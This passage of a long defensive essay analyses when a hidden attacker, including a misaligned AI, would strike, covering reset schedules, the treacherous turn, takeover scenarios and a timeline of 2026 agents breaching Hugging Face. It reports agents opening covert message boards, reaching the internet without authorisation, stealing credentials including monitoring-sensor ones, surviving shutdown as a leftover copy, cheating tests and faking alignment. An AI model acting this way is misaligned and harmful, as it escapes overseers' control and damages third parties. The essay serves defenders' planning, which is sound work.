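| 0.8 | 0.8 | **12.5** (best) | **10.7** |

The last two rows show the effect of stealth. When stealth is 0.1, using the resource nearly always destroys it, so the attacker should save it. When stealth is 0.8, using it adds no risk, so the attacker may as well use it every year.

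The equation implies that the attacker would act when the stakes are at least w(P − S)V, the future value it puts at risk by acting. In the first row this threshold is about 2.6, so the attacker would act at stakes of 3 but not 2.

An attacker also has more reason to wait when the stakes vary more. If they never change, as for a criminal selling stolen card numbers, the attacker has no reason to wait. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker in the first row should wait for one of the top two faces instead of any of the top four.

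Axelrod and Iliev find that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, fits the model. It relied on four unpatched software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was low. Its stealth was good, since it went undetected for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the model, the best choice is to use such a weapon quickly, and its makers apparently did. China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 doesn't fit. China's control of the supply could have lasted for years if left unused, but China used it to free a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and other countries then invested in their own production. A real attacker can misjudge when to act, so defenders shouldn't use the model to decide when they are safe.

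### Resetting systems without waiting for an alarm

If a clean record is weak evidence of safety, defenders may do better to act on a schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but neither can see who holds the resource until they move. Each player's score rises with the time they hold the resource and falls by a fixed amount with each move they make.

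Suppose an attacker needs five days of control over a server to break even on a break-in. If the defender resets the server every nine days and the attacker doesn't know when, each break-in gains at most four and a half days of control on average, so the attacker loses by playing and should give up. In general, to deter the attacker, the time between resets must be less than twice the break-even time, or ten days in this example.

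An attacker who can learn when the last reset happened is harder to drive out. It can break in just after each reset and keep control until the next, so the defender has to reset more often than every five days. Where that is impractical, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues recommend making reset times unpredictable in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. They also advise making resets quick and easy, for instance by running software on virtual machines that staff can restore in minutes, and splitting a secret key across several servers so that a thief must break into all of them.

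FlipIt measures the share of time each side is in control, while irreversible harm depends on whether the attacker gets enough uninterrupted time. This difference changes the advice about random timing. The table gives the chance that an attack started just after one reset finishes before the next, assuming each reset sends the attacker back to the start. The random resets are equally likely to happen on any day.

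| Time the attack needs | Reset exactly every 21 days | Random resets, 21 days apart on average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 100% | 49% |
| 30 days | 0% | 24% |

Random timing helps against the shorter attack but gives the longer one a chance it wouldn't otherwise have. An attacker that can keep trying unnoticed would need about four attempts to succeed. If a company can reset at intervals shorter than the attack, it should therefore never leave a gap between resets that is longer than the attack, whether or not the dates are predictable.

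Bowers and colleagues recommend monitoring as well as resets, because information about the attacker helps the defender time the resets. *FlipThem* describes a version of the game in which players can check who holds the resource before retaking it, which would save money if resets are expensive. With a misaligned AI, the defender also has to decide what to reset. Rebuilding the freight company's servers would remove the agent's hidden programs, but if the agent acquired its aim in training, reinstalling the same agent would bring the aim back.

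### The treacherous turn

The *treacherous turn* is Nick Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to attack openly.

The AI's hidden advantage is people's trust. That trust has high persistence, because it lasts, and may even grow, as long as the AI behaves well. It has almost no stealth, because an open attack would end it. The stakes are also extremely uneven, since lasting control is worth far more to such an AI than anything it could steal on an ordinary day. Axelrod and Iliev found that each of these conditions favours patience.

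Bostrom thinks the AI might not always try to survive until then. If it expects its developers to build a successor with similar aims, it might let them shut it down, or malfunction in a way that reassures them about the next system. The turn also doesn't require earlier deceit. *Treacherous Turn*, a LessWrong entry on the idea, notes that a weak agent may cooperate because trade is its best option and stop once it can take what it wants by force. Such an AI may have no plan to turn beforehand, so asking about its plans might reveal nothing.

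An AI that does plan ahead would also consider how quickly people could respond. If the freight company normally needs 15 days to respond but would need 25 over a holiday, the holiday is a better time to strike, and a moment that left no time for a response would be best. The analyst should therefore use the slowest response time that the attacker could wait for, rather than the average.

Defenders also have some control over the stakes. Axelrod notes that negotiators can divide a treaty, such as one on troop withdrawals, into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side gains much by suddenly breaking it. A company could give an AI new powers in small steps, and an impatient attacker might then reveal itself over something small. The company would also need to limit the AI's total power, because a patient attacker could accept each step until it had enough.

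### Reasons to act early

Waiting is risky for the AI too. Rob Wiblin pointed out to Karnofsky that a newer model may replace it. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that training may change the AI's aims, and that its developers may abandon it for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be weaker than people expect, and still worse than humans at many tasks. The essay suggests such an AI would weigh how fast its aims are likely to change against how fast its chances of success are improving.

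Suppose the AI gets only one attempt, so stealth is zero, and that it values later success as much as earlier success. Each month of preparation closes a tenth of the gap between its current chance of success and certainty, so its chance is 10% after one month and 19% after two. Each month also carries a fixed risk that retraining or replacement ends the plan. The AI should wait only while another month of preparation raises its chance of success by more than that risk lowers it.

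| Monthly risk of losing its chance | Persistence per month | When it acts | Chance of success when it acts | Chance of success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | Month 17 | 83% | 59% |
| 10% | 0.90 | Month 7 | 52% | 25% |
| 30% | 0.70 | Month 2 | 19% | 9% |

The overall chance is lower because the AI may lose its opportunity before it acts. Frequent retraining helps the defenders in this example, even though it makes any attack come earlier. But a company that prepared for an attack after 17 months might not be ready for one after seven, so it should speed up its detection and response as it retrains more often.

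The prospect of retraining gives an AI reason to act early only if it expects retraining to change its aims. The essay considers whether an AI might learn to protect its aims during training, which would let it wait.

Better detection can raise the attacker's threshold for acting if it catches resources in use, or lower it if it finds unused ones. In the die example with persistence at 0.8, monitoring for attacks might cut stealth from 0.8 to 0.1. The attacker then stops acting on every roll and waits for a three or higher. If the defenders also start searching for unused resources, such as hidden copies and stolen passwords, and persistence falls to 0.2, the attacker should go back to acting on every roll. An AI that knows a better detector is coming next month has a reason to act before then, so defenders have a reason not to announce the date.

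Rival AIs also lower persistence. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for software flaws, someone is more likely to find and report a given flaw before an attacker who already knows about it uses it. The attacker should therefore use it sooner. Rivals could similarly expose an AI's hidden access, or seize power first. If they add a separate 10% monthly risk to the 10% monthly risk in the table, the AI acts in month 4 instead of month 7, with a 34% chance of success.

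Two hidden rivals might make each other even more impatient. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines how a small chance of attack can grow when each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. Axelrod and Iliev's model doesn't include this effect, because in it the attacker can't influence the stakes or the risks.

Hurried attacks also tend to be less effective. The Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which followed soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, spread to 30,000 workstations. But Axelrod and Iliev note that mistakes in the program suggested haste. The company noticed the attack quickly, and clean-up took only four days.

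### Attackers that don't calculate

Today's AI systems may not plan this way. David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that an AI needs both long-term goals and an understanding of its own situation before it would deceive people strategically. He thinks neither is likely to emerge in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and that they are unlikely to develop in a dangerous order later. However, MIT AI Alignment, a student group, built a demonstration from research by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model hid its real preferences when it detected human oversight. This is evidence that a model can behave differently when people are watching, but it doesn't show a model delaying an attack until the best time.

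Behaviour like this doesn't require a mind. Muehlhauser recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with small self-copying programs that evolved through mutation. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that had sped up. The rate rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to respond to the inputs in the test environment by "playing dead" and to copy themselves quickly everywhere else. The programs had no plan, so calculating the best time to strike would not have helped predict their behaviour, but their good test results were still misleading.

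Several people who replied to *Can the AI afford to wait?* doubt that the first dangerous systems would time an attack well. One expects some systems to try to break out too early and others to wait too long. Another argues that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would more likely trade, negotiate or argue openly for what it wants than gamble on a takeover. That seems plausible where people would honour a bargain with an AI, but an AI would have less reason to try if it expected them to retrain it as soon as it revealed its aims.

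The models also assume a single attacker with one threshold, but many copies of a misaligned AI may run at once, with different instructions and memories. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.1% chance per month of acting too soon, there is a 63% chance that at least one does so in a given month. If the copies all reason alike, they might all wait, and the single-attacker model would be a fair approximation. Defenders can't tell in advance whether the copies will act independently or alike, so they should treat one copy's clumsy attempt as a reason to investigate all the others.

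## Attacks whose first visible sign comes too late

An attacker that can choose when to act would prefer an attack that nobody can stop in time. One example is a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to contain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private names this same fear, though Axios considers it plausible but unlikely.

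Four mechanisms can leave defenders without usable warning, even if somebody understands the first visible sign at once. A real attack could combine them.

| Mechanism | Time to irreversible harm (H) | Detection time (D) | Response time (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads before it shows | Unchanged | Longer | Longer if people doubt a harm they can't see |
| The attack starts everywhere at once | Shorter | Often shorter too | Longer, because no place can spare help for another |
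| The attack destroys the ability to respond | Shorter if the loss is permanent | Longer if the attacker also blinds the sensors | Longer, perhaps without limit |
| A single act does the harm | Ends with the act | Longer than H, unless somebody notices the preparation | Irrelevant once the act is done |

### Harm that spreads before it shows

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might have the information to cause a new pandemic on their own. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), which Esvelt co-wrote, describes two kinds of pandemic that could make societies collapse.

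A "Wildfire" pandemic is fast, deadly and obvious. A society could break down if too many of the people who provide food, water, power and policing died or refused to go to work. Defenders would notice such a disease quickly but might not respond in time. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected nearly half of Europeans within 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. The US government's goal is to make vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new virus. Even if it met that goal, a virus that spread as fast as Omicron would infect nearly half the population before the vaccine was widely available.

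A "stealth" pandemic causes few symptoms at first and serious illness years later, as HIV does, but spreads much faster. It could infect most of humanity before anybody fell seriously ill. Doctors rarely sequence the virus behind a mild cold, and they would have no reason to look for this one.

But the virus would still have to multiply, and that would leave evidence. Gopal and colleagues propose sequencing sewage and looking for any genetic material that is becoming steadily more common. This might detect the virus in weeks or months instead of years, although the Nucleic Acid Observatory's estimate that 2% of people would be infected by the time of detection shows that even this could be too late to contain an outbreak.

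Governments would also find it harder to act once they recognized the attack. Politicians would have to order expensive measures while nobody was in hospital, against a harm that scientists expected after the next election. Gopal and colleagues want governments to recruit, in advance, respected scientists and doctors who could publicly assess a suspicious virus within days. They think signs of deliberate engineering would very probably be obvious to these experts. That may be true if the attackers are human, but a more capable attacker might be better at hiding its work.

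But infection need not be the point of no return. Gopal and colleagues expect at least a year between infection and serious illness. Researchers could use that time to look for a treatment, and they did eventually find drugs that hold off AIDS. If they found a treatment, early detection would have saved people who were already infected.

### Attacks that start everywhere at once

Most countries had some notice of Omicron because scientists in southern Africa sequenced it before it had spread widely elsewhere. If a pathogen appeared in many countries at once, no country would have that warning.

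Suppose that infections double every three days. If an outbreak starts with 1,000 infections instead of one, it reaches any later total about 30 days sooner. A sewage monitor that flags the virus at a fixed level of infection also flags it 30 days sooner, so the time between the flag and the later total stays the same. The larger start mainly weakens the response, because no region has doctors or equipment to spare.

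The same applies to the city with broken water pumps, ten days of stored water and a four-day repair. Suppose ten such cities lose their pumps on the same day and the country has only one repair crew with the right parts. The crew finishes the second city on day 8 and the third on day 12, so eight cities run dry even though everybody knew about the problem from the first hour.

An accident in July 2024 had a similar pattern. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many of the machines by hand, and it took about ten days to get 99% of them running again.

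### Minutes of warning

A nuclear first strike combines the other two mechanisms, since it is irreversible and is meant to destroy the other side's ability to respond.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost immediately. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and existing defences couldn't reliably stop hundreds of them, so the harm to the targeted cities becomes irreversible at launch.

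The minutes of warning matter for a separate harm, losing the ability to retaliate. An attacker would probably target command centres and missile silos, and the victim would have to confirm the attack, make a decision and send orders before they were hit. A country can try to launch its own missiles within that time, which makes a false alarm extremely dangerous. It can also keep submarines at sea that need no warning to survive the strike and could retaliate days later. This makes a first strike less attractive.

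A first strike would also be less of a surprise than missile flight times suggest. States take years to build their missiles, and their rivals count the silos by satellite, so even if the date of an attack is secret, the other side has had decades to prepare.

An AI agent could do something similar on a small scale if it had permission to delete a company's only backups. The company might notice the deletion within a minute and still have no backup to restore from. It would have needed to spot the risk earlier, when someone gave the agent that permission.

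### Mirror life

All known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins from left-handed ones. *Mirror life* would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to create one, warned in *Science* against doing so.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise invaders partly by their molecules' handedness. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants, which would have little defence against them. The bacteria would also have few natural predators, so they might spread through the environment and remain there permanently.

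Early detection would help less with mirror bacteria than with an ordinary disease. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to deploy countermeasures across whole ecosystems. If they are right, no response would be fast enough once mirror bacteria had established themselves in the wild. The researchers want work on the bacteria to stop well before that point, because laboratory safeguards can fail and other people could remove them.

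They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms or certain key components, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of the materials. They want several difficult, expensive and slow steps to stand in the way of anyone who tries. Each step would lengthen H and give defenders another chance to notice the attempt before there is anything that could escape.

The warning has since gained a lot of support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a German government advisory committee on biosafety backed its main findings. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the scientists' estimate that mirror life is probably at least a decade away, and calls this a window of opportunity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before then. That work may need to move quickly, because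 AI could speed up the research, and United Nations University notes that scientists have already made several of the basic parts of mirror life.

Rules have been slower to follow. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Writing rules is difficult partly because mirror molecules can make useful drugs. An expert roundtable described in the UK government's *Mirror life* stressed that regulators should distinguish these molecules from organisms that can reproduce.

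Experts also disagree about how far to restrict mirror-life research. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll taken at a meeting that year. Eighty percent of respondents thought governments should already be considering regulation, but only 27% wanted an immediate ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms, while 31% opposed one and 42% were unsure. If defenders wait for experts to agree, much of the decade could pass before they act.

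### Two accounts of an AI attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose to a superintelligent AI. In the book's illustrative scenario, an AI called Sable secretly escapes from its developer, gathers money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that leaves people with cancer. Everyone can see the disaster, but people don't know that Sable caused it, and they give AI more computing power to find cures.

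In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that gave people one last chance. A disaster that served as a warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, for example, AI companies might say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against terrorists. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to small incidents, so that when an AI does escape, it follows many failed attempts that were no longer news.

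They list several warning signs that have already appeared, including AIs that lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, but they worry that nobody will treat any sign as a reason to stop. If they are right, more sensors would do little to shorten detection time, and agreeing in advance on which signs should trigger a response would help more.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In the catastrophic one, an American company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned AI, which designs its own successor.

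| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Tests suggest that the AI is sabotaging research into how to control it |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI |
| December 2027 | People have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, not knowing that it will inherit the AIs' misaligned aims |
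| Mid-2030 | The successor kills most people within hours, using biological weapons that have spread unnoticed |

In the scenario, the killing came without warning, but people had lost control about two and a half years earlier. Before losing control, they had roughly three months of warning, and newspapers had reported the story. The committee hesitated because the evidence was circumstantial and a Chinese rival was only two months behind. Meanwhile, the AI was running much of the company, including its cybersecurity, and the people who wanted to stop it couldn't get a decision. The scenario therefore gives more reason to worry about slow responses than about attacks without warning.

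After people lose control, the AI waits for years, longer than it needs to, so that it is more certain to succeed. People trust it more with each week that nothing happens.

### Would the rest of the world have better defences too?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, finds the final attack implausible. He points out that in the scenario AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people's defences have hardly improved. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, air filters and germicidal lamps in buildings.

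Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold. Telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening their immune systems might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so this would bring the number down to one or fewer, and the disease would stop spreading.

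The threefold reduction, however, depends on a test that recognises the disease. If a new pathogen got past the test, the other two measures would still cut transmission sixfold, leaving each person to infect two or three others. If each person infected two others, one case would take about 20 rounds of infection to lead to a million new cases in a single round, compared with six rounds if each person infected 12. Clean air can therefore delay the point of no return even if nobody has detected an attack.

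Buterin thinks a collective defence can work only if three conditions hold. The AI must not control all the local forces that provide physical security, it must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He is more optimistic than most security experts about the second condition, because he expects developers with good AI to find the bugs in critical software before releasing it.

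Buterin doesn't expect people to win a biological war cleanly, and his calculation leaves out mirror life. But he argues that an AI with a powerful position to lose might not attack if the attack had a good chance of failing even partly.

Most of the replies are about who would build these defences. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival, trustworthy AI could defeat any particular plan if it prepared carefully, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario's. But the leading AIs in the scenario are all misaligned and work together, so no such rival exists. He fears that even a trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind.

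In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski adds that if misaligned AIs did the research, they could simply not produce any defence that would stop them. Yudkowsky doubts that people would build defences early enough anyway. He asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Tom Davidson partly defends Buterin. He suggests that human experts could list the 50 defences they find most promising and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replies that people probably wouldn't agree that a missing project was evidence of bad intentions. Davidson also argues that a six-month lead matters less if an attack, like the defences, depends on physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

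Buterin has the stronger case if only one AI is misaligned and the defenders have capable, honest AIs of their own. His case is much weaker if the defenders rely on the attacking AI for their research. It also depends on installing the filters and lamps before the attack, and most buildings currently don't have them.

### Whether there would really be no warning

Even an attack that gives no warning once it starts may leave signs during preparation, because the attacker needs materials and a place to work, and usually trials and helpers as well.

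In March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The authorities had warnings that the passengers did not. The cult had killed people with the same gas in Matsumoto nine months earlier, and neighbours had complained of fumes from its compound. On 1 January, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of the gas near the compound. The cult then got rid of most of its stock, and the batch it hurriedly made for the subway was impure, which probably saved many lives.

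Aum had also tried to spread biological agents several times in earlier years. Those attempts didn't make people ill, and nobody recognised them as attacks at the time. So trials can leave signs, but the signs of a failed one may be easy to miss.

A more capable attacker might need fewer trials and make fewer mistakes in each. The table shows the chance that defenders recognise at least one trial, assuming they recognise or miss each trial independently of the others.

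| Number of trials | Chance of recognising each one | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |

Suppose the attacker also has to buy a controlled material, and the seller's checks have a 50% chance of exposing the attack. The chance of some warning in the last row then rises from 5% to 52%. Greater intelligence reduces the need for trials more than the need for physical materials, although a clever attacker might find an uncontrolled substitute.

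The attacker could also skip the trials and accept a higher risk of failure. Suppose its plan has a 90% chance of working after trials and a 60% chance without them. Trials are worthwhile only if they have less than a one-in-three chance of exposing the attacker. If defenders can raise the chance of exposure above that, the attacker is better off skipping the trials. Defenders may then never see a trial, but the attack has a 40% chance of failing.

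The main disagreement is over how much an AI could learn without trials. Demski argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of, so objections to particular plans prove little. This is a good reason not to rely on a list of known attacks, but a better plan can still depend on facts that nobody has measured, such as how a new disease would behave in billions of different people. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that three astronauts died in a fire during a test of Apollo 1, although NASA's engineers understood every component. An AI with only one chance to attack would also risk such surprises.

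The claim that an attack would kill everyone needs further support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. But this objection doesn't rule out irreversible harm, because an attack that fell well short of extinction could still leave the survivors unable to regain control.

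Preparation for an attack may not give warning, though even a capable attacker may leave some signs. An analyst should estimate the chance of noticing the preparation separately from the chance of responding in time after the attack begins. If defenders have no chance of responding in time, their chance of stopping the attack depends entirely on noticing the preparation.

### Defences that don't wait for an alarm

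Suppose the first visible sign of the attack on the freight company appears on day 80, the harm becomes irreversible on day 90, and the response takes 15 days. Even if the company recognises the sign immediately, its response finishes on day 95, five days too late. Paying for better analysis of the sign would be a waste of money unless it also made the response faster. The company needs measures that are already working before the sign appears.

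It could control what an attack requires. For example, a person could have to approve every purchase of outside computing capacity before the agent makes it. That would slow the attack and might expose it during preparation. Controls on the components of mirror life would work the same way. Such controls are especially important where no response could repair the harm.

Screening can produce an earlier sign, as sewage sequencing would for a stealth pandemic, but it has to run continuously and cover things that nobody yet suspects. The response also has to fit into the extra time that screening provides. If screening moved the freight company's first sign only from day 80 to day 74, staff would have one day to recognise it.

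Other protection works without an alarm. Ventilation and germicidal lights reduce infections whether or not anyone knows about a new virus, and scheduled resets can remove an intruder that nobody has found. Protective equipment in a warehouse helps only after somebody decides to hand it out. Gopal and colleagues want equipment for essential workers that is as protective as breathing only air from a high-quality filter, which they say cuts the risk of infection nearly 10,000-fold. They recommend that governments save time in a Wildfire pandemic by listing these workers, storing equipment near them and signing delivery contracts in advance. These preparations would not help in a Stealth pandemic until somebody noticed the virus.

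Buterin calls this approach armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves, and wants defenders to do more of it. Kokotajlo agrees that it is preferable where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. The approach suits airborne disease, since most infections happen indoors, where people can clean the air. Mirror life is better handled by prevention, because nobody can protect a whole ecosystem from it.

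People have to pay for all these measures before they know whether an attack is coming, but they can test many of them without waiting for an attack. A school can check whether new filters reduce absences from colds and flu, and the freight company can spend a weekend running on its offline backups.

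## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed

Several real incidents in 2026 left records detailed enough to measure the same intervals as in the imaginary freight company example. In most of them, AI agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than gain power over people, so these were not deliberate attacks. But the agents did things nobody had authorised, and somebody had to notice and stop them.

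The best-documented case is the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report gives many of the times to the minute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and 13, but not how OpenAI noticed and responded. The dates for the response, and for nearly everything before July 7, therefore come from OpenAI alone.

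### From the first message to the breach

In the spring, OpenAI was training and testing agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. The agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26, some agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

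The next warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents kept going until they overloaded the service late on July 4 (all times are UTC). The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

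The agents got their first confidential data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. Later that day they ran their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At the time, it did not know which AI model was responsible.

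OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, at 12:03 p.m., OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the test at 5:37 p.m. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because somebody had used them in the breach. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

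### Seeing and understanding

| Interval | Length | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message (May 12) to a team noticing (about May 26) | 14 days | Nobody had seen it |
| Team noticing to the first alert (June 27) | 32 days | Nobody who could respond had understood it |
| First alert to taking the service offline (July 5) | 8 days | Responders didn't think it called for stopping the test |
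| Agents back online (July 8) to the next alert (July 19) | 11.5 days | Nobody had seen it |
| That alert to starting to stop the test | 5.5 hours | Investigation |
| Hugging Face's announcement (July 16) to OpenAI making the link (July 20) | 4 days | Each company had only part of the evidence |
| The link to public disclosure (July 21) | 1 day | Confirmation and first containment |

The alert on July 19 came 68 days after the first message. For about 25 of those days, nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen anything. For another 40, from May 26 to July 5, somebody there had seen something. The remaining three days fell between the shutdown of the service and the agents' return to the internet. OpenAI therefore took longer to understand what its staff had seen than to see it.

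Information was shared poorly within OpenAI. Even while the company was repairing the service on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

June 27 is harder to classify. The responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing, which is usually the difficult part, but they didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. Recognition therefore came only on July 5, which gives a detection time of 54 days from the first message.

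Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the breach two weeks later. OpenAI acted on July 5, but the rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. The model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the old message board was running. OpenAI found that agents had learned during training to probe their surroundings and improvise ways of communicating, and that rewards had reinforced this behaviour. The rebuild removed only what the agents had left on the service, so it couldn't undo this learning.

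### 1,200 agents and no alert

The 11.5-day delay after July 8 is the most surprising because there was so much activity to notice. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board had more than 50 users within a few hours of its first message. By the end of July 13, the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files there, roughly 14,000 a day.

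A detector that adds up weak evidence would have noticed this activity very quickly, but nobody was using one to monitor it. OpenAI used AI to monitor its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but mainly when staff used agents for coding, and less often in research tests.

OpenAI has since extended that monitoring and estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Responders took 5.5 hours to begin stopping the test on July 19, so a day's notice could well have been enough. But the people paged would also have had to decide to act, and the staff on call on June 27 decided not to, even though they had two weeks' notice.

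OpenAI has a new rule that addresses that problem more directly. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under that rule they would have had to pause the test on June 27, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also drawing up triggers for escalation, which would serve much the same purpose as agreeing in advance on a response to each warning level.

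Even 5.5 hours gave these agents time to do a lot. At 2:43 p.m. on July 19, after the alert but before the first attempt to stop them, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker that wanted to blind the defenders could have tried to use those credentials. About two hours later, an agent created a new administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

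The response also took longer than 5.5 hours if it includes shutting down every copy of the model. OpenAI reported that all workloads from that family of models were shut down by July 23, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert. The leftover version may have been harmless because these agents were trying to pass a test, but an AI trying to survive could have aimed to keep such a copy running.

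### How late was too late?

The margin depends on which harm the analyst chooses. One candidate is the theft of Hugging Face's private source code, which is irreversible because nobody can be sure a stolen copy has been deleted. The agents downloaded the code at 12:50 a.m. on July 13, five days after they regained internet access. OpenAI's detection time was 11.5 days and its response took another 5.5 hours, so its margin was about minus 6.7 days.

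Hugging Face came much closer to responding in time. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the last action it could recover took place at 2:14 p.m. on July 13, about 13 hours after the download. That puts the margin at roughly minus 13 hours, even without knowing when Hugging Face recognised the attack, because only the total of detection and response time matters.

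Hugging Face noticed the agents before they did worse harm. Many people download AI models from its site, and it found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or apps. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the hacking tests.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, just under 58 hours passed between the first theft of confidential data and the last recovered action. Most of that time fell on a Saturday and Sunday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security had produced signals, but Hugging Face didn't connect them or raise their priority in time. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

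OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 fell on weekends too. This was probably chance, because the agents could only work while OpenAI was running its tests, but an attacker that could choose when to act might well choose a weekend.

The defenders also had some luck. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped running around the start of July 12, including every major coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. They don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off access. If those runs had continued, the agents might have done much more damage in the same 58 hours.

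### When the defenders' own tools refused to help

After stopping the agents, Hugging Face still had to find out what they had done. Its logs held more than 17,000 recorded actions, too many to read by hand quickly. It first gave the logs to leading AI models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

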